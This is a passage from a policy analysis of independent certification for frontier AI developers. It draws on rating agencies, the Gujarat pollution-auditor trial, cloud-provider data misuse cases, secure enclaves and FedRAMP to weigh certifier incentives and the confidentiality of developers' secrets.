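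Rating agencies seem to have treated important clients better. Bolton and colleagues cite research by He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies rated large issuers of structured products (securities assembled from many separate loans) more favourably than small ones. This finding alone does not prove favouritism, because large issuers might have sold safer products. But agencies had reason to fear losing large clients. In a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in subprime mortgage securities. The market for certifying frontier AI would be even more concentrated.

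Griffin and Tang found a similar pattern within a single agency. The team that brought in business judged certain structured products less accurately than the internal team that monitored them afterwards, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. A general lack of skill at the agency can't fully explain this, because both teams worked there.

More competition among rating agencies did not make ratings more accurate. Becker and Milbourn studied corporate bond ratings as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch's share grew, ratings became higher and less accurate, according to Competition Policy International's summary of the study. This fits the theory that issuers shop for favourable ratings, though other changes in the bond market over the same years could have contributed.

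### The Gujarat experiment

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial among factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year and reported pollution readings to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if plants no longer chose and paid them.

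Under the old system, audit teams needed a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licences. Despite these safeguards, both auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

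The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

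Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with an independent team's measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

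| System | Auditors' readings | Back-check readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old: plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New: random assignment, central payment, back-checks, pay for accuracy | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the back-checks found 55.7% of readings across all pollutants within the limits, while auditors reported 84.5%. The new system reduced this excess of 28.8 percentage points by 23.4 points, or 81%. Auditors therefore passed roughly 65% of the readings that should have failed under the old system, and 14% under the new one. These are net rates, so the actual false-pass rates would be higher if auditors also wrongly failed some readings. The rates are close to the 60% and 10% assumed earlier for the lax and the strict certifier in Tarn's scheme, which suggests that a false-pass rate of 60% is plausible.

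The new system might have worked only because it attracted more honest auditors. To check, the researchers looked at firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, the share of readings reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system. The comparison is less certain when it uses the gap between audits and back-checks, because fewer plants had both. The estimated improvement is still sizeable, but there would be about a 12% chance of a result at least that strong if the new system had made no difference.

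About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

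The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely penalized plants that were only slightly over the limit, so they had little reason to cut pollution even when auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

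The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment and back-checks separately. They made several changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They also argue that the measures depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win clients. Without an adequate fee, an assigned auditor might not take the readings at all.

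The evidence on two of the measures is weaker than the main result because it comes from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, while plants under the old system showed no such jump. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a back-check at one of their clients, presumably because they realised that back-checks could happen there too.

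Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warn that these estimates rest on strong assumptions, and that the effects could weaken after the two years they studied, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Other ways to choose and pay the certifier

The Gujarat researchers changed both who chose the auditor and who paid. A scheme for frontier AI could change only one of these, or change neither and make false reports more likely to be discovered.

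| Arrangement | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays | Effect on the certifier's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed-party-pays | Developer | Developer | g is high, because the developer can leave |
| Assignment | Scheme owner | Developer, at a fixed fee | Lowers g, because the developer cannot leave |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through a levy | Lowers g, and removes negotiation over fees |
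| Provider pays | Provider | Provider | Replaces the wish to please the developer with a wish to please the provider |
| Rotation | Developer, for a limited term | Developer | Lowers g as the end of the term approaches |
| Back-checks | Unchanged | Usually the scheme | Raises p |

The simplest change is for the scheme owner to assign the certifier. Tarn would still pay, but it would deposit a fixed fee before the examination and could not dismiss the certifier. Bolton and colleagues analyse a similar rule for credit ratings, which New York's attorney general negotiated with the three main agencies in 2008. Issuers had to pay in advance, whatever the rating. In the model, this rule ends an agency's incentive to inflate a rating but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for a better one, so Bolton and colleagues would also make every rating public. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee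 may do careless work. The scheme owner would therefore also have to inspect the certifier's methods.

Assignment requires the scheme owner to be independent of the developers. If it were an industry body, the companies awaiting examination could influence who examined them. Assignment also requires several certifiers to choose from, because random selection from a list of two offers little protection if one is known to be lenient.

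With a pooled fund, assessors would not be paid directly by the companies they assess. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, leading AI companies would pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company.

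A levy on capital spending would collect too little from developers that rent their chips, because rent is not normally capital spending. A levy on computing costs would cover them, and the provider could collect it with the rent. A 0.05% levy on Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $4.5 million. The same levy on Tarn's four-month, $293 million order would raise only about $146,000, which might not pay for a team of specialists for two months. Either the rate would have to be higher, or large developers would have to subsidise examinations of smaller ones.

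The fund would need rules to prevent its contributors from influencing the certifiers. If two developers supplied most of its income, they could threaten to stop paying, and the certifiers would know it. A contractual or legal duty to contribute would be safer than a voluntary promise. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

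The provider needs an accurate answer, which is a reason to have it pay, but it may also prefer a particular result. A provider with a competing model may want the developer to fail, and one that needs the rental income may want it to pass. If the provider also chose the certifier, the certifier could gain by giving whichever answer the provider preferred. A hyperscaler with several large customers would be a more valuable client than a single developer, so g could be higher than when the assessed company pays. A provider could avoid these problems by contributing to a pooled fund, as long as it had no say in who examined its customers.

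There is also a theoretical case for keeping payment with the developer. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares markets where sellers buy certification with markets where buyers do. If sellers pay, a seller that does not seek a certificate reveals that its product is probably poor, so buyers learn something even without an inspection. If buyers pay, the certifier earns most when they are unsure about quality, so it sets its price to keep them unsure. But the paper assumes that certifiers report truthfully, and the evidence from Gujarat shows how badly that assumption can fail. In Tarn's case, every developer also has to apply for a certificate to get its chips, so the decision to apply reveals nothing.

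Rotating certifiers has a poor record when used alone. Gujarat limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant, but auditors still reported false figures. A certifier near the end of its term has little to gain from pleasing its current client, but if developers choose their certifiers, a reputation for leniency can still help it win the next one. In frontier AI, there would be so few certifiers that a departing one might also expect to return in a few years. Each change would also require teaching a new team how the developer's systems work, which takes time and exposes secrets to more people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

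Brundage and colleagues consider other payers, including insurers, regulators and corporate customers in high-risk industries. They see insurers as a natural choice because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. This would work best for harms an insurer can price. If a stolen model caused damage far beyond the policy's limit, the insurer would bear only part of the loss, so it would have no reason to pay for an examination thorough enough to prevent the rest. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

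### When the truth is harder to measure

In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker used the same equipment and standard procedures to measure the same pollutants. Some facts about a frontier developer are almost as easy to check. A second team can count the accounts with access to the weights, or ask an engineer to try to copy a file. If the certifier reported 12 accounts and the second team finds 300, the certifier would have to explain the difference.

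Tests for dangerous skills leave more room for honest disagreement. One team may conclude that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, and another team with better tools or an extra month may get it to do so. The first team may have been lenient, or may just have had less time. Careful certifiers would stay away from a scheme that punished every disagreement, but if the scheme punished none, a dishonest certifier could always claim to have made an honest mistake.

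This uncertainty lowers p. Suppose a scheme back-checks 20% of examinations, as in Gujarat, and the second team can prove a false pass in three cases out of four. The chance of discovery is then 15%, enough to satisfy the incentive condition for a certifier with ten equal clients but not for one with five. If the second team can prove only one false pass in four, the chance falls to 5%. Back-checking every examination would raise it to 25%, enough for a certifier with five clients but not for one with three. With so few developers, a scheme would do better to re-examine some of the evidence from every developer than all of it from one in five. It would still need to lower g through assignment.

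Paying certifiers for accuracy would be risky where the truth is uncertain. The Gujarat auditors earned more when their reports matched the back-checks, which measured pollution well. A certifier paid to match a second opinion on a model's capabilities might try to predict that opinion instead of investigating for itself. The certifier and the second assessor might then run the same familiar tests and overlook the same danger.

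The scheme owner could check a certifier's report against faults planted in advance. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With the help of a few Tarn employees, the scheme owner could create a harmless test account with excessive permissions and record whether the certifier found it. The test would be worthless if those employees warned the certifier. The test would also measure only how well the certifier finds the kinds of faults someone thought to plant, and it is hard to see how anyone could safely plant a dangerous skill in a frontier model.

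In Gujarat, more honest reports made the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because those plants could expect the regulator to penalize them. But if Tarn expects its provider to keep the chips running after a suspension, an honest certifier will give Tarn little reason to secure the weights.

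## Keeping a developer's secrets from a competing provider

A certifier must be honest and also keep what it has seen confidential. How much Tarn gains by showing its secrets to a certifier instead of the provider depends on whether the provider would misuse them. Competition authorities have investigated this question in online shopping and, less thoroughly, in AI.

### What competition authorities found

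Amazon runs a marketplace for other sellers and competes with them as a retailer. In 2019 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon used those sellers' private data in its own retail business. *Cases AT.40462* (2022), the decision that closed the case, sets out the Commission's preliminary findings. Amazon's retail arm could see every rival seller's revenue, prices, shipments, refunds and page visits in real time, while each seller could see only its own. The retail arm's automated systems used such data to decide which products to start or stop selling, what to charge and how much to stock.

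The sellers' contracts did not limit Amazon's commercial use of the transaction data. Amazon had an internal policy that employees should look at confidential information only when their jobs required it, but every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system that held individual sellers' data.

Amazon disagreed with the findings, and the Commission accepted binding commitments instead of ruling on whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised that its employees and automated tools would not use sellers' non-public data for its retail business. The promise lasts five years and an independent trustee monitors it, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. If Amazon breaks the promise, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without having to prove an infringement of competition law. The UK's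 Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained a similar commitment.

The evidence on AI comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in January 2024 ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about the partnerships between the three cloud companies and the two developers. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, such as models and training methods. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership let the two companies exchange engineers, and a company in the study called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology.

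The cloud companies planned to use what they learned. At least one intended to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Another internal document described such partnerships as a bridge until the company's own model became competitive.

The FTC's documents show motive and opportunity for misuse, but not misuse itself. The developers had agreed to the partnerships, which brought them investment and discounted computing, and the FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The documents date from September 2024 or earlier, so they do not cover the contracts of 2026. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that two FTC commissioners issued a partly dissenting statement on the report. It considers the report's significance uncertain because the FTC's priorities appear to be changing under the Trump administration.

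The Amazon case comes closer to documented misuse, but it is a weaker guide to how a cloud provider would treat Tarn. Most marketplace sellers are small and have to accept Amazon's terms, while a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing can negotiate. Cloud companies also already promise not to look at customers' data without permission. Neither authority documented a cloud provider copying a customer's weights or training code against the customer's wishes.

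Tarn would still have reason to worry. The Amazon case suggests that a company with two roles may use whatever data its contracts allow, and the FTC's report shows that cloud companies want to learn from the developers they supply. A safety condition that let the provider read Tarn's training plans would give it a new opportunity to do so. But if Tarn already shares its models and methods with the provider under a partnership, a certifier would protect much less.

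On 25 June 2026 the European Commission gave its preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules*. If the Commission confirms this view, the companies will have six months to comply. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Amazon's marketplace promise seemed to match the Act's rules, according to MLex's *Amazon data commitments match DMA obligation, EU’s Vestager says*. The two cloud businesses might therefore face a similar ban on using customers' private data to compete with them.

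### Who sees what

The table compares what the provider would know about Tarn in three situations, and what the certifier would know.

| Information | Provider today | Provider as examiner | Provider with a certifier | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and hardware telemetry (readings of how the chips are working) | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it if Tarn or the provider supplies it |
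| Training plans | Can estimate the size and dates of the run | Sees them | Same as today | Sees the parts that the standard covers |
| Model weights | Stores them, but promises not to read them | Would at least need to query the model | Same as today | Queries the model, but needs no copy |
| Evaluation results | Sees what Tarn publishes | Sees them | Learns whether Tarn passed | Sees them |
| Security weaknesses | Knows those in its own buildings and network | Sees Tarn's too | Learns whether Tarn passed | Sees Tarn's, and perhaps the provider's |
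| Final certificate | None exists | Does not need one | Sees it | Issues it |

A certifier prevents the safety condition from giving the provider more information than it has today, above all the training plans, the test results and a list of weaknesses in Tarn's defences. It doesn't hide anything the provider already sees.

The certificate itself can reveal information about the developer, especially when the certifier refuses or delays it. A refusal from the strict certifier in the earlier example would raise the provider's estimate that a developer is non-compliant from 20% to 82%. A competitor may also learn about the model from a delay. If a certificate on completed tests usually takes three weeks and Tarn's takes eight, a rival might guess that the testers found a dangerous skill, which could mean the model is unusually capable.

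The scheme could make these signals harder to read by announcing decisions on fixed dates and by showing "no valid certificate" in its register whether an application is pending, refused or withdrawn. Tarn could also apply early enough to leave time for a second attempt before its chips are due. These steps would not hide a suspension during a run, because the provider has to stop the chips.

If the public register records each examination when it begins, Tarn's rivals learn that it is preparing a large run. The scheme owner could instead seal the entry and open it after the decision, or after a set period if Tarn withdraws. A detailed reason for an exclusion could also reveal the system that Tarn wants to hide. If the certifier chose from a short list of standard reasons, such as "access denied" or "not enough time", the provider could judge how cautious to be without seeing a description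 of the system.

### Contracts and working rules

The certifier's first safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement. It should name the people who may see Tarn's material, forbid them to use it for anything but the examination, and set a deadline for destroying their notes. It must also let the certifier publish its result over Tarn's objections and warn the authorities of an immediate danger. Otherwise, Tarn could use the agreement to suppress a bad finding.

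Such an agreement has limited force, because Tarn may never learn that somebody broke it. If a rival adopts one of Tarn's training methods six months later, Tarn may not be able to tell whether the rival heard about it from the certifier or invented it independently. Amazon's internal policy had a similar weakness, because it prohibited employees from opening certain data but left them able to do so. The certifier should therefore set up its computers so that only the people examining Tarn can open Tarn's files.

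Competitors that plan to merge face a comparable problem. They need to know whether the merger makes sense, but they should not learn each other's prices in case it falls through. So they often use a clean team. This small group, often made up of outside advisers, reads both companies' data and gives the executives only totals or conclusions.

A provider could set up its own clean team to examine Tarn and keep that team separate from its AI laboratory. This would be simpler than building a certification scheme, but the evidence on such internal separation is discouraging. At Amazon, far more people could reach the data than the policy intended. At least one company in the FTC's study publicly described its investment in a developer as separate from the developer's cloud contract, partly because different teams handled them, but internal documents suggested that several companies linked the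 two. A clean team inside the provider would also work for executives who want their own models to succeed. An outside certifier has no laboratory to favour, although it may have other clients that compete with Tarn.

The certifier can also avoid taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Two examiners could read Tarn's permission settings on a computer in Tarn's office and take away only their conclusions.

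Reading on site makes back-checks harder, because a second team needs to see the same evidence months later and Tarn might have changed it. The certifier can solve this by keeping a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number computed from its contents, while Tarn keeps the file itself. If Tarn alters even one character, the fingerprint no longer matches. But the fingerprint can't show whether the file was originally accurate.

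Splitting the assignment limits what each examiner learns. One could check who has access to the weights, while another reviews the tests for dangerous skills without seeing the training plan. But nobody may notice a conflict between what different examiners see. Somebody has to see Tarn's attested computing, dataset and expected capability to tell whether all three agree. The lead examiner could compare them at Tarn's office and record only whether the figures are consistent.

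Brundage and colleagues also propose having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The certifier would then have to trust the summary. If Tarn's own model wrote it, Tarn could have trained or instructed the model to leave things out, so both sides would need to agree on the model and the instructions beforehand.

Redacted reports are useful for readers other than the provider. An insurer might want to know which parts of Tarn's security the certifier examined, and Tarn could give it a version of the report that omits system names and unrepaired weaknesses. The certifier should approve the redactions, because otherwise Tarn could remove an embarrassing finding and call it confidential.

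### How a secure enclave works

All these rules rely on people behaving well. A secure enclave reduces that reliance by letting a program use Tarn's secrets without showing them to the certifier or to the machine's operator. Suppose the certifier has 400 confidential questions about making biological weapons and wants to know how many Tarn's model can answer. The test would run in six steps:

1. Tarn and the certifier agree on a test program and on what it may output, such as the number of correct answers. Both read the code, but they develop it with invented data, so neither needs to see the other's secrets.
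2. The processor loads the program into an isolated area and encrypts the memory there, so that other software on the machine and the people who run it can't read the contents.
3. The hardware measures the code by computing a fingerprint of the program and of the software beneath it. A changed program would have a different fingerprint.
4. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. A checking service confirms that the signature came from genuine hardware. (Engineers call this step attestation, but it has nothing to do with a developer's attestation about its safety practices.)
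5. Tarn compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If they match, Tarn sends the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, and the certifier sends its questions in the same way.
6. The program runs the test, releases only the agreed result and shuts down, which erases everything else.

The certifier never holds the weights, and Tarn never sees the questions, so Tarn can't train its model on them. Both sides still have to read the code carefully in the first step, because an enclave would run any program they had both approved, even one that leaked pieces of the weights through its results.

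### What the OpenMined pilot tested

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, as far as they knew, it was the first practical test of AI evaluation by two organisations in the enclave of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI.

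The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, a small, old public model, in place of its confidential models, and the institute contributed five rows of a biology dataset in place of its confidential tests. Each organisation kept its material on its own server and gave the researcher a mock version to write the code with. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and Nvidia's and Microsoft's services checked the enclave.

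The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues treat this as the main finding, because engineers can speed up the computing more easily than the negotiation. Participants also found the technical detail heavy and wanted a simpler sign that the enclave was sound, like the padlock in a web browser.

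The pilot shows that two organisations can approve and run a test together in this way. It doesn't show that the method would protect a frontier model, because neither side put a real secret at risk. GPT-2's design was public and the researcher could see all of it, whereas Tarn would want to hide its model's design too. The pilot also didn't test a large workload spread over many enclaves. Trask and colleagues warn that such a setup could leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

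Speed may not be a serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite a performance loss of less than 5% for the H100's enclave. The 27 minutes would also matter little in an examination that takes two months, although the lawyers and security staff on both sides would probably take much longer to agree if real secrets were involved.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, has partnered with the company Mithril Security on a proof of concept for using enclaves to enforce rules about AI. The project focuses on deploying models securely, so it would not replace a trial with a confidential frontier model and a certifier's real test questions.

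### What an enclave cannot protect or check

If Tarn's certifier runs its tests on the provider's machines, the company Tarn wants to keep out physically controls the hardware. An enclave should still protect the weights, since it is designed to work without anyone having to trust the cloud company. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier enclaves, for example by disturbing the chip or observing side effects of its work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. A commercial provider has fewer tools than a state and more to lose if a customer catches it, but it does have physical access to the machine.

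The provider may also help check the enclave. In the pilot, Microsoft hosted the machine and ran one of the two checking services. Trask and colleagues point out that anybody could run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever does. Tarn and its certifier should therefore choose a service that the provider doesn't control. That may be harder when the provider designs its own chips, because it may also control the keys used to authenticate the hardware report.

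Some chips can't run these tests. Google's TPUs did not yet support this kind of enclave when elsiejang1 described them in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so the certifier might have to test a copy of the model on other hardware. It would then need evidence that the copy matches the model Anthropic uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the same code and weights run in both places, but this requires trustworthy hardware in both.

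The certifier could run the tests in a third company's data centre instead. Testing needs far fewer chips than training, so Tarn would not have to move its whole operation. But it would have to send the weights to another site, which the certificate would also have to cover because a thief could attack it.

There are also many conditions an enclave can't check. A program inside one could count the accounts in Tarn's permission records and confirm that no more than 12 can open the weights. It couldn't discover that Tarn had left a backup server out of the records, or that two engineers share a password. It also couldn't establish whether Tarn's managers would delay a release after a bad test result. To check these things, the certifier has to interview people, watch them work and hear from employees who report problems. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to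 be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

Even a perfectly secure test may give the wrong answer. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of AI evaluation is still young, so many important properties of a model may remain hard to verify after engineers solve the security problems. An enclave can confirm that Tarn's model answered 31 of 400 questions correctly, but not that the questions were a good test of the property being evaluated.

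For now, enclaves could supplement an examination of Tarn but not replace it. The certifier could use one to run tests on the model, where both sides have secrets and the result is a number.

### When the certifier leaks

A certifier that examines several developers knows things about each that the others would like to know. It may also hold a list of the weaknesses in every client's defences, which would be valuable to anyone who wanted to steal a model. Suppose each organisation that holds Tarn's security findings has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others. If Tarn and the certifier both hold a copy, the yearly chance that a thief obtains the findings is about 4%. If a back-check team also holds one, the chance rises to about 6%. A break-in at a certifier with five clients could also expose all five.

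A certifier with many clients has a stronger reason to report honestly, but it also has more secrets to leak, which complicates the choice between large and small certifiers. Keeping the evidence on the developers' premises eases this conflict, because the certifier then holds mostly fingerprints and conclusions, and a thief could steal less from it.

A certifier's staff can give away a developer's secrets without copying a file. An examiner who has spent two months at Tarn might tell its rival, "Most developers test for that earlier", and unintentionally reveal something about Tarn. Cloud companies and developers exchange engineers to transfer knowledge, but a certifier's staff could transfer it by accident. Companies already accept some of this risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely open sensitive material to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers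 under controlled terms.

The scheme could require a waiting period before an examiner works on a competitor or takes a job there. Specialists are scarce, and a waiting period would require more of them. If an examination takes six people two months, one team could examine five developers in ten months without a waiting period. With a one-year wait, the scheme would need five teams, or 30 specialists, not counting back-checks. With a six-month wait, each team could examine two developers a year, so three teams, or 18 specialists, would be enough.

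Six months might be long enough for a training method to lose much of its value, since the field moves quickly. A security weakness stays valuable until Tarn repairs it, so the restriction for weaknesses should last until the certifier has confirmed the repair.

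## What FedRAMP's record shows

American government agencies that keep data in a commercial cloud have to trust a company whose security they can't easily inspect. Since 2011 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has tried to solve this problem by having outside assessors examine each cloud service against common rules. The cloud company chooses and pays the assessor. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. FedRAMP lists the services it has approved in a public catalogue called the Marketplace.

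Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted a service for itself, and agencies sometimes read the same security requirements differently. FedRAMP offers one assessment that many agencies can use. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, requires an agency to presume that an approved service's assessment is adequate, unless the agency needs stronger security or finds the assessment seriously deficient. By then, agencies had reused approvals hundreds of times, across more than 300 services. A certificate for a frontier developer could save work in the same way. Anthropic, for example, rents from at least four compute providers, which could all rely on one examination.

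According to its *Independent Assessment Services*, FedRAMP relies on outside firms because they let the programme grow with demand without a large assessment staff of its own, and because the vendor then pays for the first assessment instead of the taxpayer. FedRAMP may also assess a service directly, but its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) describes this as "extremely rare".

### From accreditation to monitoring

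An assessor first needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), which checks it against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. FedRAMP (2026) requires the assessor to pass an A2LA review every year and a full reassessment every two years. If A2LA finds a problem, the assessor has 75 days to correct it. If it misses that deadline, FedRAMP lists it as "in remediation" on the Marketplace and demands a corrective plan. An assessor that loses its recognition twice can never regain it.

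The rules also address conflicts of interest. A firm that has advised a vendor on a service can't assess that service for two years, and assessors must report any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. But vendors still choose their assessors, so even an accredited firm has an incentive to keep the vendor satisfied.

Under the process FedRAMP set up in 2012, the vendor signs a contract with an assessor, which writes a testing plan for FedRAMP to approve. The assessor then tests the system and writes a Security Assessment Report on its findings and the remaining risks. The vendor responds with a schedule for fixing each weakness. Two officials can then accept the risk. An agency's authorising official decides whether the service is safe enough for that agency, and FedRAMP's director decides whether the approval is sound enough for other agencies to reuse.

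After approval, the vendor reports on its security every month and undergoes a new assessment every year. If the vendor doesn't fix a problem, the agency can demand a corrective plan, then suspend its approval and finally revoke it, according to FedRAMP's *ConMon Performance Management*. But the agency can keep using the service during a suspension. Tarn's contract would be stricter, because its chips would stop when the certifier's register showed a suspension.

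Young also wanted FedRAMP to monitor mainly how a vendor manages changes, so that vendors could repair and update their services without asking permission each time. Tarn's certifier could likewise check whether Tarn always reviews who will gain access before it moves copies of its weights, and the certificate's annex could then be shorter. The certifier would still need to be told about the largest changes, because employees might ignore the procedure.

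### What assessments cost and how good they are

In November 2026 FedRAMP listed 557 certified services. The Marketplace also lists recognised assessors, but its front page gives no total. Coalfire, one of the assessors, calculates that it is associated with 50.7% of the 11,738 recorded uses of an assessment package, more than the next two firms combined. Coalfire was advertising its own position, and a few popular clients could account for much of that share. Still, FedRAMP would find it awkward to withdraw recognition from a firm connected with half of all uses. A market of two or three certifiers for frontier AI would have the same difficulty, with nobody to take over the work of a firm that deserved to lose its accreditation.

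Good figures on the cost of obtaining a FedRAMP approval are scarce. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, gathered answers from six agencies and 13 vendors for its report *Cloud Security* (2024). Few had data on what they actually spent, and their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things.

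FedRAMP didn't know what assessors charged, because vendors pay them directly. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed that vendors report the price, hours and dates of each assessment. In February 2026, FedRAMP dropped another proposal, to publish prices in the Marketplace, because nearly all industry commenters had raised concerns, although nearly all agency commenters had welcomed it (FedRAMP, 2026).

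A scheme for frontier AI should require certifiers to report fees and hours to the scheme owner from the start. Otherwise nobody can tell how much a certifier stands to lose by failing a client, or whether a cheap examination was also a short one. Certifiers should also report the dates of each examination, because a developer with chips due on 1 June can't plan around an examination of unknown length. Agencies and vendors told GAO that they had trouble getting timely responses throughout FedRAMP's approval process.

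Accreditation has not ensured good work. Vendors complained to GAO about inconsistency among assessors. At a meeting in fiscal year 2024, FedRAMP told assessors that reports with inadequate documentation or with inaccurate or incomplete testing were a persistent problem and forced vendors to resubmit their packages. The assessors complained that training junior staff was expensive. FedRAMP and A2LA then proposed revisions that tried to satisfy both sides. The revisions would add a practical examination for penetration testers (specialists who try to break into a system), but would also cut compulsory training from 32 hours a year to 24 and no longer require junior assessors to hold professional certificates. Specialists in frontier AI are scarcer than cloud assessors, so certifiers would probably press for similar concessions.

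### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP issued new rules in June 2026. Authorisations are now called certifications, and four classes, A to D, replace the old low, moderate and high levels. Third-party assessment organisations are now called "independent assessment services". FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* gives a legal reason for the last change. Under its founding memorandum, the programme had to rely on third-party assessments, whereas a 2022 law makes FedRAMP itself responsible for assessing services and allows, but does not require, it to use outside firms.

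The accreditation requirements hardly changed. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* identifies one significant addition, that an assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years to keep its recognition. Some firms had paid for accreditation just so they could sell advice, which accreditation doesn't test. If five frontier developers each had one examination a year, the ten examinations every two years would let at most five certifiers meet FedRAMP's minimum. Two examinations in two years is also very little practice for a certifier judging dangerous skills, a subject that is still unsettled.

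The assessors' work changed much more, especially under FedRAMP 20x, a new route to certification that began as a pilot. Assessors must now check whether the vendor implemented each security measure as documented and whether the measure has the intended effect. They should inspect the working system, including its code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents and screenshots. If the vendor claims that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor checks the firewall's settings and then looks for evidence that it blocks the traffic. Tarn's certifier should work the same way. For example, a rule requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights offers little assurance until someone has tested it by trying to make a copy alone.

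Where FedRAMP itself grants the certification, assessors no longer write a separate report or recommend whether the service should pass. They give the vendor a summary of their findings, including failures and disputes, and check that the vendor's file includes the summary with its meaning unchanged. FedRAMP then decides. Assessors still usually make a full recommendation when an agency sponsors the service under the older Rev5 rules. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* predicts that these rules will end by late 2028.

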